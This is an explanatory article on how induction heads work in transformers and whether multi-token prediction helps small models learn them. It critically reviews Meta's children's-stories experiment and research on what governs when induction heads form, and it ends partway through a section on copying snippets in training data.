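# What multi-token prediction does to induction heads and algorithmic reasoning in small models

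## What are induction heads, and what is multi-token prediction?

Multi-token prediction trains a language model to predict the next several tokens (words or pieces of words) at each position in a text. The standard method, next-token prediction, trains it to predict only the next one. An induction head is a small component that develops inside many language models during training. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token in the text and makes the model more likely to output the token that followed it there. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Idrissi and colleagues, 2024), a study from Meta, found that small models completed patterns from earlier in a text far more accurately when trained to predict two tokens per position instead of one. Multi-token prediction also raised accuracy on a polynomial arithmetic task.

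### The parts of a transformer

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Common words are often single tokens, while rare words and invented names are usually split into two or more. A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. It starts as the token's vector, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

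Much of the computation in a layer happens at each position separately, but attention heads carry information from earlier positions to the current one. Each layer has several heads running in parallel. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can draw on, and it gives more weight to positions whose keys better match the query. It then uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, and the values determine what information is moved. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable operations, which makes the induction circuit much easier to follow.

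Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. During training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens as input, even where its own prediction was wrong, a setup called teacher forcing. When the model generates text, its input includes its own output, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Gloeckle and colleagues argue that teacher forcing favours good very short-range prediction, possibly at the expense of longer dependencies, and this was one of their reasons for changing the objective.

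### How the induction circuit works

Suppose a story introduces a character with an invented name made of two tokens, A at position 10 and B at position 11. At position 50, A appears again, and the model has to predict the next token. The name never occurred in training, so the weights hold no statistics about it, and the only evidence for B is earlier in the story.

The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the token before it and copies information about that token. At position 11, it writes "preceded by A" into the residual stream. The stream also keeps B's identity, because it has enough dimensions to hold both in separate subspaces.

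The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 50, its query encodes A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote to the residual stream, so the key at position 11 encodes "preceded by A" and matches the query. The induction head therefore attends to position 11, where the value encodes B, and its output raises the logit of B. Because the keys are shifted by one token, the match falls on B, the token after the earlier A, rather than on the earlier A itself. Elhage and colleagues call this coupling K-composition, since one attention head's output feeds into another's keys. They also note that models that keep position information in the residual stream can use a second algorithm.

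The rule works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues showed this with sequences of random tokens that they repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though the random tokens had none of the usual patterns of language. When the current token has not appeared earlier, an induction head in their model attends to a special token at the start of the text and contributes nothing.

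*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) later found the same circuit in the weights of a very small model. The model was a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each, trained to recall the label of an item from a list of item-label pairs. In the first layer, every position attended to the one before it. The second layer matched the queried item against what the first had retrieved, and the output layer converted the result into a prediction. Both heads started as ordinary attention heads and took on these roles through training. In a simplified version of the model, three numbers describe the whole circuit, one for each operation. When only these three could change during training, the circuit emerged in much the same way, but slightly faster.

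### Why the circuit needs two layers

The reason, according to Muşat and colleagues, is that B and the second A have no information in common at the outset. In a single-layer model, the key at position 11 can reflect B and its position, but not the token before B. The attention from the second A to B is therefore the same whether A or some other token came before B. Elhage and colleagues found that a one-layer model without multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the usual position-by-position sublayers, amounts to a set of fixed tables that record which token tends to follow which, and how an earlier token changes the odds of a particular continuation. These tables have no useful entry for an invented name.

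Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a formal version of the claim. In their task, the correct output at each position is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. The proof uses a text of the form

$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \ldots e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

in which the $f$'s are arbitrary bits and the $e$'s are all 0 except for a single question mark. Since the text ends with another question mark, the correct final output is the bit just after the earlier one. An attention head in a single layer computes a weighted average in which each position's contribution depends only on its own token and place, given the final question mark. That average can be rebuilt from a summary of the bits and a separate summary of everything else. The summary of the bits does not depend on where the earlier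 question mark stands, so it has to serve for every possible placement, which means it must carry all $k$ bits. Yet it consists of only $m+1$ numbers for each attention head, where $m$ is the width of the vectors. It follows that

$$h \cdot m \cdot p = \Omega(n),$$

where $h$ is the number of attention heads, $p$ the bits of precision and $n$ the length of the text: the product must grow at least in proportion to the length. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed $h$ and $m$ and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) gives a construction with just one attention head per layer and no MLPs, whose first layer stores the pair of previous and current token at every position.

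The theorem is about growth with length, and it does not by itself exclude a one-layer solution at the scale of the small experiments. Gloeckle and colleagues' smallest model is 128 dimensions wide and has four attention heads per layer. If we assume 16 bits of precision, the product of width, heads and bits is 8,192, which is larger than the 2,048-token context in their induction experiment. The evidence that one layer falls short in practice comes from trained models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied models of many sizes and saw induction heads form, abruptly and early in training, in models with more than one layer, but never in the one-layer model. They then altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the position before it. With this change, one-layer models made markedly better predictions late in a text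 than early in it, which they could not do before. The change supplies what the previous-token head supplies in an ordinary model, so the result is good evidence that one-layer models had lacked this information.

### A component and a score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Attention patterns alone are enough to score every head in a model for prefix matching. To test what a head contributes, researchers ablate it, which means removing it while the model runs and measuring how much worse the predictions get. In small models without MLPs, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the improvement in prediction from earlier to later parts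 of the text. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational.

Induction capability is a model's measured accuracy at completing a pattern from earlier in the text, whatever circuit produces the answer. Gloeckle and colleagues measured how often a model correctly predicted the second token of a two-token name that the story had already mentioned. An induction head is an obvious way to score well on this test, but a model can also get some answers right by cruder means. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 attention heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree, making tokens from earlier in the text more likely to appear again. Such copying will sometimes complete the name correctly without using any information about which token followed which.

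*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports an ablation of two-layer models that removed the first-layer attention heads' direct contribution to the output but left the induction circuit intact. At the end of training, the ablation reduced accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, however, those heads had been lowering the loss by some route other than the induction circuit, so a researcher who watched only the loss at that stage could have mistakenly credited the improvement to induction heads.

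An induction head can also make a prediction worse. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Once induction heads had formed, the models did worse on "Potter" because they now predicted "Dursley" again. How much an induction head improves a score therefore depends on how often the test text repeats itself.

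Induction heads are easy to confuse with induction capability because the same term is sometimes used for both. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), for instance, defines the induction head as a function from strings to strings, which makes it a task rather than a part of a network. Gloeckle and colleagues write in their abstract that multi-token prediction favours the development of induction heads, but that experiment measured accuracy, so it establishes a change in induction capability. Induction heads plausibly caused the change, but confirming this would require examining attention patterns or running ablations on the same models.

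### From one target to n

Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{1:t}$ for the text up to and including it. Next-token prediction minimises

$$L_1 = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Multi-token prediction, in the form that Gloeckle and colleagues train, minimises

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid x_{1:t}).$$

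With $n = 1$ the second formula reduces to the first. If $n = 3$ and each word is one token, then in "The cat sat on the mat" the targets at "cat" are "sat", "on" and "the", and the targets at "sat" are "on", "the" and "mat". Except near the edges of the text, each token is a target three times, from one, two and three tokens earlier. Training still uses teacher forcing, so the model receives the correct text at every position, and only the list of targets gets longer.

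The sum treats the $n$ predictions as separate, so the prediction for the second token cannot depend on the first token. Suppose that a sentence could continue with either "New York" or "Los Angeles". The second prediction has to divide its probability between "York" and "Angeles". Even a perfect model would have some loss here that next-token prediction avoids, because a next-token model receives the correct first word before predicting the second.

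### The parallel architecture

The model that Gloeckle and colleagues built has a trunk, a stack of transformer layers that reads the text and produces one vector per position. On top of the trunk sit $n$ prediction heads, each of them a single transformer layer and each responsible for one distance ahead. All of them pass their output to the same unembedding matrix. In symbols,

$$P_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid x_{1:t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f_u(f_{h_i}(f_s(x_{1:t})))\big),$$

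where $f_s$ is the trunk, $f_{h_i}$ the prediction head for distance $i$, and $f_u$ the unembedding. Since a prediction head is a full transformer layer, it contains attention heads of its own and can move information between positions.

Ordinary text generation uses only the first prediction head, which predicts the next token. Together, the trunk and that head form a normal transformer. *Multi-token prediction models and baselines*, the model card for four 7-billion-parameter models from the study, numbers their layers as one continuous stack and notes that users can ignore the extra prediction heads. Those heads can also speed up generation by drafting several tokens ahead for the model to check together, which made a 7-billion-parameter model about three times as fast on code.

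During training, the errors of all $n$ prediction heads propagate back into the trunk. The later targets can therefore improve next-token output only by changing the trunk and the unembedding, which all the predictions share. If a small model gets better at induction after training to predict two tokens at once, the second target must have changed what those shared parts compute.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, chose a sequential design for its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the module for each additional token combines the previous module's representation with the embedding of the correct token just before the one it predicts. Each later prediction can therefore use the intervening tokens, which the parallel design does not provide. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next among the models that use the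 sequential version. Gloeckle and colleagues had also tried stacking their prediction heads, without feeding in the intervening tokens, and saw no significant improvement over the parallel design.

### What equal parameters do to depth

Extra prediction heads add parameters, which alone might improve a model's performance. To keep the parameter count equal, Gloeckle and colleagues remove $n-1$ layers from the trunk when they add $n-1$ layers as prediction heads.

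The rule shortens the path from the input to the next-token output. Let $L$ be the number of layers in the next-token model, with $L-1$ in the trunk and one as the prediction head. A model with $n$ prediction heads has a trunk of only $L-n$ layers. Its next-token path goes through the trunk and one head, so it is $L-n+1$ layers deep. The table applies this formula to the layer counts that Gloeckle and colleagues list. They state the rule at the start of their experiments on real data and say that it always holds in what follows. The table is based on the assumption that it also holds for the small synthetic tasks.

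| Model size (parameters) | Next-token model | Two-token model | Four-token model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 million | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 million | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 30 million | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 100 million | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| 300 million | 25 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 billion | 36 | 35 | 33 |
| 7 billion | 32 | 31 | 29 |

*Layers on the route to the next-token output. The 3-million-parameter model has fewer layers than the 1-million one but is twice as wide.*

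Every two-token model in the table still has enough layers on its next-token route for the two-layer induction circuit. A four-token model with 3 million parameters would have only one layer on that route. However, Gloeckle and colleagues compared only one-token and two-token training in their induction experiment.

Multi-token training reduces depth proportionally more in small models. At 3 million parameters, two-token training removes a quarter of the layers used to predict the next token, while at 7 billion even four-token training removes less than a tenth. In ordinary generation the extra prediction heads are idle, so the multi-token model also uses fewer parameters than the next-token model it is compared with. Any advantage it shows in next-token output is therefore achieved with a shallower network, and if it does worse, the missing layers may be as much the cause as the training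 objective.

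## Do small models learn induction better when they predict two tokens?

Gloeckle and colleagues tested induction on children's stories. At each of seven sizes, they trained two models to predict the next token and two to predict the next two tokens. They measured how well each model completed a name it had seen only in that story. The two-token models did far better up to 30 million parameters but had no advantage at 100 million.

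### Invented names in children's stories

The models range from 1 million to 1 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Each model trained for 100,000 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or 26.2 billion tokens in total. Training made up to 90 passes (epochs) over the simple stories. If the full schedule amounts to 90 epochs, the corpus held only about 290 million tokens.

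Gloeckle and colleagues took 100 stories from the test split and gave the characters randomly generated names that the tokenizer splits into two tokens. They measured how accurately the model predicts the second token of a name that the story has already mentioned. To predict the first token, the model has to anticipate from the plot that a name is coming, and whose. Once the first token has appeared, the model can copy the second from the earlier mention, so predicting the second token is a nearly pure test of induction.

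This score measures accuracy on a name's second token, so a higher score does not imply that a model has become better at recalling which name to begin. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes transformers trained on a toy problem that required resuming a sequence from earlier in the context. They used separate mechanisms to restart the sequence and to continue it, and they learned to continue it much earlier in training than to restart it. Checkpoints of OLMo, a language model, showed a similar gap between the first and second tokens of the answer in a translation task.

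### The advantage ends at 100 million parameters

Gloeckle and colleagues present the accuracies in a plot, without a table. They report that the next-token models with 1, 3, 10 and 30 million parameters learned either practically no induction capability or much less than the two-token models. From 100 million parameters upwards the advantage disappears, and they write that two-token training hurts on this test, but do not say by how much. On code, the same study found the opposite trend, with multi-token training helping only the larger models.

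Depth cannot explain why the small two-token models did better. If the equal-parameter rule applied here too, they had one layer fewer than the next-token models. The next-token models were also deep enough for an induction circuit. *Structural Inference* (2025) identified one in transformers with only two layers and no MLPs, trained on next-token prediction on part of the Pile, a large and varied text collection. Every next-token model in the stories experiment had more than two layers, so the small ones more likely failed because of the training data or the training procedure.

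The missing layer could contribute to the harm at larger sizes, though it is a small loss at these depths. Another possible cause is that the second target takes up capacity in the trunk that the next-token output could otherwise use.

Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, offers another possible explanation. He splits the gradient (the signal for how to change the weights) from each later prediction into two parts. One part pulls the later prediction towards the model's own next-token prediction for the same word, which the model makes with more of the text in view. The other part depends on which word actually came next. Teoh found that this second part is noisy and interferes with next-token learning, more so in larger models. When he kept it out of the trunk, next-token predictions improved at every size from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. He did not test induction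 on stories, so the connection is a conjecture. It would fit a pattern in which the harm from multi-token prediction grows with model size, while the benefit ends once a model has learned induction.

### Where a name receives a training signal

The invented name from the earlier example, with A at position 10 and B at position 11, shows how a second target might help. Here the name appears again at positions 50 and 51 of a training story, in the phrase "and then A B smiled at". The table lists the tokens that each objective trains the model to predict around this second mention.

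| Position | Current token | Target in next-token prediction | Targets in two-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | and | then | then, A |
| 49 | then | A | A, B |
| 50 | A | B | B, smiled |
| 51 | B | smiled | smiled, at |

In next-token prediction, B is a target once, at position 50. The current token there is A, so this is the ordinary case for an induction head.

Two-token prediction adds B as a target at position 49, where the current token is "then". An earlier "then" doesn't help predict the name, so the model has to work out which character the sentence is about to mention and copy B, the second half of the name, from position 11 before the first half has appeared again. At position 48, it also has to copy A one step early.

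Two-token prediction doubles the number of loss terms that require retrieval at the second mention of an invented name, from two (A at 49 and B at 50) to four. But it also doubles the number of terms for every other token, so the share that depends on retrieval is unchanged. Doubling the whole loss does little by itself, because Adam, the optimizer that Gloeckle and colleagues used, largely cancels out changes in overall scale.

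The balance does shift for a two-token name that is common in the training stories. If B nearly always follows A, the model can memorise the pair and predict B at position 50 without looking back. At position 49, the memorised pair helps only if the model can already predict A, and the evidence for A is in the story. Say the corpus has 100 equally common names and this story has two characters, equally likely to come up. At position 49, a model that ignores the story gives B a probability of one in a hundred, for a loss of 4.6. A model that retrieves the two names gives it one half, for a loss of 0.69. Retrieval saves the same amount on A at position 49 under either objective, and on A at position 48 under two-token prediction if the model can tell that a name is coming. Two-token prediction therefore raises the number of loss terms that retrieval lowers from one to three while doubling the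 total number of terms, so retrieval's share rises by half. For a common name that is a single token, the share again stays the same.

Even an increase of at most a half may be enough to explain the large gap between practically no induction and a good deal of it. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, so a modest increase could determine whether a small model makes the transition within its training budget.

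Gloeckle and colleagues think multi-token prediction has this effect because it helps a model learn to transfer information between positions, which favours induction heads and other mechanisms that use the context. Once the model has these features, it can solve induction locally at the current token. In the example, a single match on A is then enough at position 50, and the next-token loss alone can train that match. The second target then brings no further benefit on this test. They suspect that it still contributes to higher forms of in-context reasoning, and they cite their results on code as evidence.

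### The books variant

If this interpretation is right, anything else that gives a model these features early should remove the advantage. Gloeckle and colleagues tested this by replacing the stories in the training data with a mix of nine parts books to one part children's stories. They reasoned that books make induction necessary sooner. Other work has also found that training data influences when induction heads form.

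The paper reports that induction capability formed much earlier in training on the mix and reached a higher level. The advantage of two-token training disappeared except in the two smallest models, those with 1 and 3 million parameters. It therefore ended between 3 and 10 million parameters, compared with between 30 and 100 million when the models trained on stories alone.

The result fits the interpretation and is the best evidence in the study that the data and the training objective can substitute for each other. But other things changed with the new mix besides the need for induction. Gloeckle and colleagues doubled the batch size and halved the number of steps, keeping the total at 26.2 billion tokens. Unless the books collection was very small, the models also trained on the same text far fewer times.

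The mix also changed which tokens appeared in training. Some tokens in the invented names never occur in the children's stories, so no model trained on the stories alone could score 100%. The models use separate tables for input and output tokens. A token absent from training keeps an essentially random vector in the input table, and training only lowers its score in the output table because it is never the right answer. Even if an induction head attended to exactly the right place, the model would still fail to produce such a token. Adding books removed this problem, and Gloeckle and colleagues give this as one reason for the higher scores.

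Part of the original advantage might come from better learning of rare tokens rather than better induction. In two-token training, every token serves as a target twice as often, and both prediction heads use the same output table. This might give small models better output entries for tokens that occur only a few times in the stories, which would raise accuracy on the invented names without any change in the attention heads. Adding books would then remove most of the advantage by making those tokens common. This explanation would also have to account for why the advantage ends at 100 million parameters on the same stories, perhaps because larger models learn more from a few examples. Scoring common and rare name tokens separately would test it, but Gloeckle and colleagues do not report those scores.

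### Two runs and a favourable checkpoint

Each point in the comparison is based on two runs with different random seeds, which is too few to estimate how much the score varies between runs. That variation could be large where induction is only just forming, since one run may make the transition and the other may not. The two-token average was higher at all four of the smaller sizes, which would happen about one time in 16 if the objective made no difference. That alone would be weak evidence, but Gloeckle and colleagues also describe the gaps as very large. Their claim that two-token training hurts larger models is much less secure, because it is based on at most three sizes and they state no effect size.

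Gloeckle and colleagues also chose which epoch to report by its test score. Each reported accuracy is therefore the run's best at any epoch, which overstates what someone would get by choosing a checkpoint without seeing the test. This inflates the results for both objectives, but more for runs whose scores fluctuate more. With only 100 stories, choosing the best of up to 90 epochs could plausibly add several percentage points.

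The choice of checkpoint strengthens the evidence for the main result in one respect. The small next-token models did badly even at their best epoch, so neither an unlucky stopping point nor a later loss of induction can explain their failure.

The experiment does not show whether the small next-token models would have caught up with more training. The learning rate might matter too. Every model had the same peak rate of $10^{-4}$, although the largest was a thousand times the size of the smallest, and small models can often learn faster with a higher rate. Gloeckle and colleagues do not report varying the rate in this experiment. If induction forms late in a small next-token model because the model learns slowly, a higher rate might narrow the gap.

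### From accuracy to attention heads

The accuracy scores alone do not confirm the abstract's claim about induction heads, since the models could have improved in other ways.

The extra target at position 49 may lead the trunk to retrieve B there during two-token training. The next-token output at position 50 could then take B from position 49 instead of searching for the earlier A. The model would score well where the text makes clear which character comes next, but worse where the name is unexpected. An induction head would work equally well in both cases. Some correct answers could also come from simply favouring unusual tokens from the context, particularly in stories with a single invented name. In a story with two, this would sometimes attach the wrong second half to a name. Gloeckle and colleagues do not analyse the models' mistakes.

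A name could also be copied as a whole. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy the meaning of a word. It proposes that when a tokenizer splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals", a head that carries the word's meaning should hold information about both pieces. A model would need this information at position 49, where it has to predict A and B together. However, the evidence comes from real words and models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a random name has no established meaning to copy. This route therefore seems less likely than ordinary induction in a model with a few million parameters.

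It is fairly easy to check a trained model for induction heads with the prefix-matching test. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applies the test to Meta's Llama-3-8B, scoring each attention head by the average attention it gives to the right tokens. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98. The smallest next-token model in the stories experiment has only 20 heads, so a researcher could inspect every one.

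A high score on this measure would not be enough to show that an attention head helps predict the correct token. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) examined the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each of two models. Two of the ten lowered the correct token's score in the normally trained model, and six did in a model with a modified training procedure. Timing also matters, because many of the prefix-matching scores in the normal model rose suddenly early in training and then declined. In the stories experiment, researchers would therefore need to measure these scores throughout training and test how each head affects the output.

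Ablation provides such a test. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an experiment on a group of attention heads that included the known induction heads. The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the experiment measured how much the repetition improved the model's predictions. Fixing the group's output at its average value removed virtually all of the improvement. This result held in six models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. For comparison, the experiment also ablated five random sets with the same number of attention heads in each layer. Running the same test on matched next-token and two-token models would show whether the extra accuracy depends on induction heads. The test would have to cover several model sizes, because circuits can change with size and ablations can point to the wrong cause, as *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*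 (2025) cautions.

The location of the induction heads would also be informative. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in the last layer of small models without MLPs. In small models with MLPs, once there are five or six layers, more of them form in the second-to-last layer. In Gloeckle and colleagues' design, the last layer before the next-token output is the first prediction head, which the second target does not train. If the induction heads were in that layer, two-token training could have helped them only indirectly, for instance by strengthening the previous-token head in the trunk. If they were one layer lower, in the trunk, both targets would have trained them directly.

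*Patterning* (2026) varied the weight of some training tokens in the loss and tracked induction heads and previous-token heads in four seeds for each weighting. Extra weight on the relevant tokens made the induction circuit form sooner, and reduced weight delayed or prevented it. This is direct evidence that changing the loss can change the attention heads themselves, whereas the stories experiment leaves that link to be inferred.

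Searches up to October 2026 found no replication of the stories experiment and no measurement of induction heads in models trained to predict several tokens. Other work has studied the objective at small scale, including *Babies Learn to Look Ahead* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2025). But Teoh wrote in October 2026 that researchers understand little about how multi-token prediction interacts with next-token prediction, even though many large models now use both.

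The nearest measurement is in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared attention patterns in two-layer models trained to find a path through a graph with either next-token or two-token prediction. After two-token training, the attention head in the first layer clearly attended to the goal, a pattern that was missing after next-token training. This is direct evidence that a second target can change what attention heads do in a small model, but it leaves open whether the same happens to induction heads in models trained on stories.

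## What else decides when induction heads form?

Next-token prediction alone produces induction heads in almost every language model with at least two layers, usually early in training. The small next-token models that failed to learn induction from children's stories are therefore unusual. The timing depends on batch size, context length and architecture, and the amount of repetition in the text affects whether induction heads form at all.

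### The phase change

A language model usually predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones because it has more context. Olsson and colleagues measured this in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, somewhat earlier in the smallest models, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which is known as the phase change. The pattern held from two-layer models up to one with 13 billion parameters, and the final difference was about the same in all of them.

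The match in timing is correlational evidence. It covers 34 models, but each was trained only once, and each larger model has only about 15 snapshots. As a rival explanation, Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine attention heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together.

The causal evidence comes mostly from small models. The altered keys that made induction possible in one layer also made the phase change happen earlier in two-layer models, as the induction account predicts. The ablations are less conclusive in models with MLPs, because removing an attention head also changes what the MLPs compute from its output.

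The later paper *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a 1-billion-parameter model whose training loss left out every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier matching pair, 31.7% of the total. After 5,000 steps, the model correctly completed a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model and 93.5% for a control whose loss left out the same number of tokens at random. This suggests that in ordinary training, models learn induction mostly from the loss on repeated pairs.

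The same model showed no sudden rise in Olsson and colleagues' measure, but it could still learn from examples when the answer was not in the prompt. On 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the examples in the prompt never contained the right answer, it scored 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. These results come mainly from one seed, but they suggest that the phase change marks the start of copying rather than of in-context learning in general.

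### Why formation is slow at first

A previous-token head barely lowers the loss if no later layer uses what it writes. The matching step in the induction head is equally unhelpful if the keys carry no information about preceding tokens. A toy calculation shows how this produces a long delay and then a sudden improvement. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the two halves, and suppose that the model's gain is their product, $ab$. Gradient training then changes each half at a rate set by the other:

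$$\frac{da}{dt} = b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a.$$

If both halves start at a strength of 0.01, they grow as $0.01\,e^t$ and reach 1 at $t = \ln 100 \approx 4.6$. At the midpoint, each has a strength of 0.1, but the gain is only 1% of its final value. Nine-tenths of the gain comes in the last quarter of the time, although both halves grow smoothly throughout.

Muşat and colleagues worked out the sequence for their minimal two-layer transformer, with $N$ item-label pairs in the context. They proved that the three parts of the circuit emerge in a fixed order:

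1. The output step comes first, after a time proportional to $N$. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context. Since this includes the correct label, passing it to the output already helps a little.
2. The matching step in the second layer comes next, after a time proportional to $N^2$. The untrained first layer also averages, so each label's position holds a faint trace of its own item. The second layer can begin to match on this trace, but the gradient is only of order $1/N^2$.
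3. The previous-token step comes last. Once matching works, the first layer has a strong gradient and learns quickly.

Each half is therefore of some use without the other, because the faint trace starts the process. The proof assumes zero initial weights and idealised inputs, but training runs with different values of $N$ showed the same quadratic growth.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* reports a plateau that looks like the first of these stages. Its two-layer models had to choose between two labels in the prompt. They learned to output one of the two labels but not how to pick the correct one, so they stayed at about 50% accuracy before improving abruptly. By holding selected activations fixed throughout training, the experimenters isolated three parts of the circuit. Each part developed smoothly, and the interaction between them may cause the sudden change. One of them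 copies the label to the output, a step that researchers had often assumed was easy. A model with only one active attention head in its second layer still learned the task, but later than a model with eight.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives evidence that the abrupt change doesn't come from a burst of unusually helpful training text. The experimenters traced the samples that most influenced induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. Influential samples from earlier or later stages worked when moved into the 100-step window in which the heads emerged. Induction continued to develop even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples in that window.

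In the toy calculation, an added loss that rewards one half of the circuit alone would shorten the delay. If it brings $a$ to 1 at the start, $b$ grows at a constant rate, without the long flat start, and reaches 1 after about one unit of time instead of 4.6. With starting strengths of 0.001, the time falls from 6.9 units to about one, so the added loss saves more time when the circuit starts weaker.

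Extending Muşat and colleagues' argument gives a similar prediction. An added loss that trained the previous-token step would turn the faint trace into a strong signal, which removes one factor of $1/N$ from the gradient for matching. The wait should then grow in proportion to $N$ rather than $N^2$. Rewarding only the output step would shorten the wait much less, since that step already forms early.

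If two-token prediction works this way on stories, previous-token heads should appear sooner than under next-token prediction, and before accuracy on the names improves. There is a proof that an added loss trains the first layer on a path-finding task, but Gloeckle and colleagues did not test whether it does so for induction. The argument can explain why a next-token model learns induction later, but not why a model might never learn it within a long training run.

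### Batch size, context length and repetition

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the training settings of small GPT-2-style models on web text. They recorded the point at which the best prefix-matching score began to climb. With $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence, induction heads emerged after about

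$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. The predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.986 when measured in tokens, and the relationship held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. Doubling the batch reduces the number of updates by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%, because each update uses twice as many.

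Induction heads formed after fewer updates when contexts were longer, which seems to contradict Muşat and colleagues' result. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context makes the search harder but also supplies more tokens and more repeated pairs per update. In natural text, the second effect appears to outweigh the first. Longer contexts did delay induction when training was measured in tokens rather than updates.

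Gloeckle and colleagues' settings on children's stories correspond to $B = 128$ and $C = 2{,}048$. For these values, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 840 updates, less than 1% of the 100,000 steps in their schedule. This estimate is rough because the text, tokenizer and learning rate all differed, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100 for a delay to explain the failures.

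Size does not explain all the weak induction results in the stories experiment either. Its next-token models with 10 and 30 million parameters outside their token tables learned little or no induction. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads in a model with 13 million parameters, counted the same way. Aoyama and colleagues saw them in a 50-million-parameter model that has only about 14 million parameters in its two layers, with most of the rest in its token table. There is no such comparison for the stories models with 1 and 3 million parameters, so those may simply be too small to learn induction easily.

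The stories themselves are the more likely cause. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from the pair statistics of web text and controlled two properties of its repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, after A was followed by some other token B. Reliability is the probability that B follows again. Across 60 trained models, the boundary between forming induction heads and failing to form them was approximately

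$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

At a frequency of 10%, B has to follow again about 37% of the time, and at 1%, about 89% of the time. Reliability had more than twice the influence of frequency, so a few reliable repetitions can have more effect than many unreliable ones.

Repetition alone was not enough to form induction heads. In another set of artificial languages, the experimenters made each token's distribution independent of the token before it and then added repeated pairs. Even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, no attention head passed the prefix-matching test, although other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour. This may be because a model first has to learn that the current token helps predict the next one.

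Children's stories often repeat names and phrases, so they may well lie on the favourable side of the boundary. But these two measures also count pairs that a model can memorise, which are probably common in simple stories with a small vocabulary. Training on the same stories many times could encourage memorisation further, whereas Aoyama and colleagues' models saw their web text only once. By their formula, the books variant's doubled batch should have increased the number of tokens needed for induction to form, so it cannot explain why induction formed earlier there.

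### Copying exercises in the training data

Adding text that requires induction is a more direct way to encourage it. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* reports an experiment that inserted snippets into natural training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. A snippet preceded half of the natural examples at the start of training, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. The experiment used models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, trained for the same number of updates with and without snippets, and averaged the results over three seeds.

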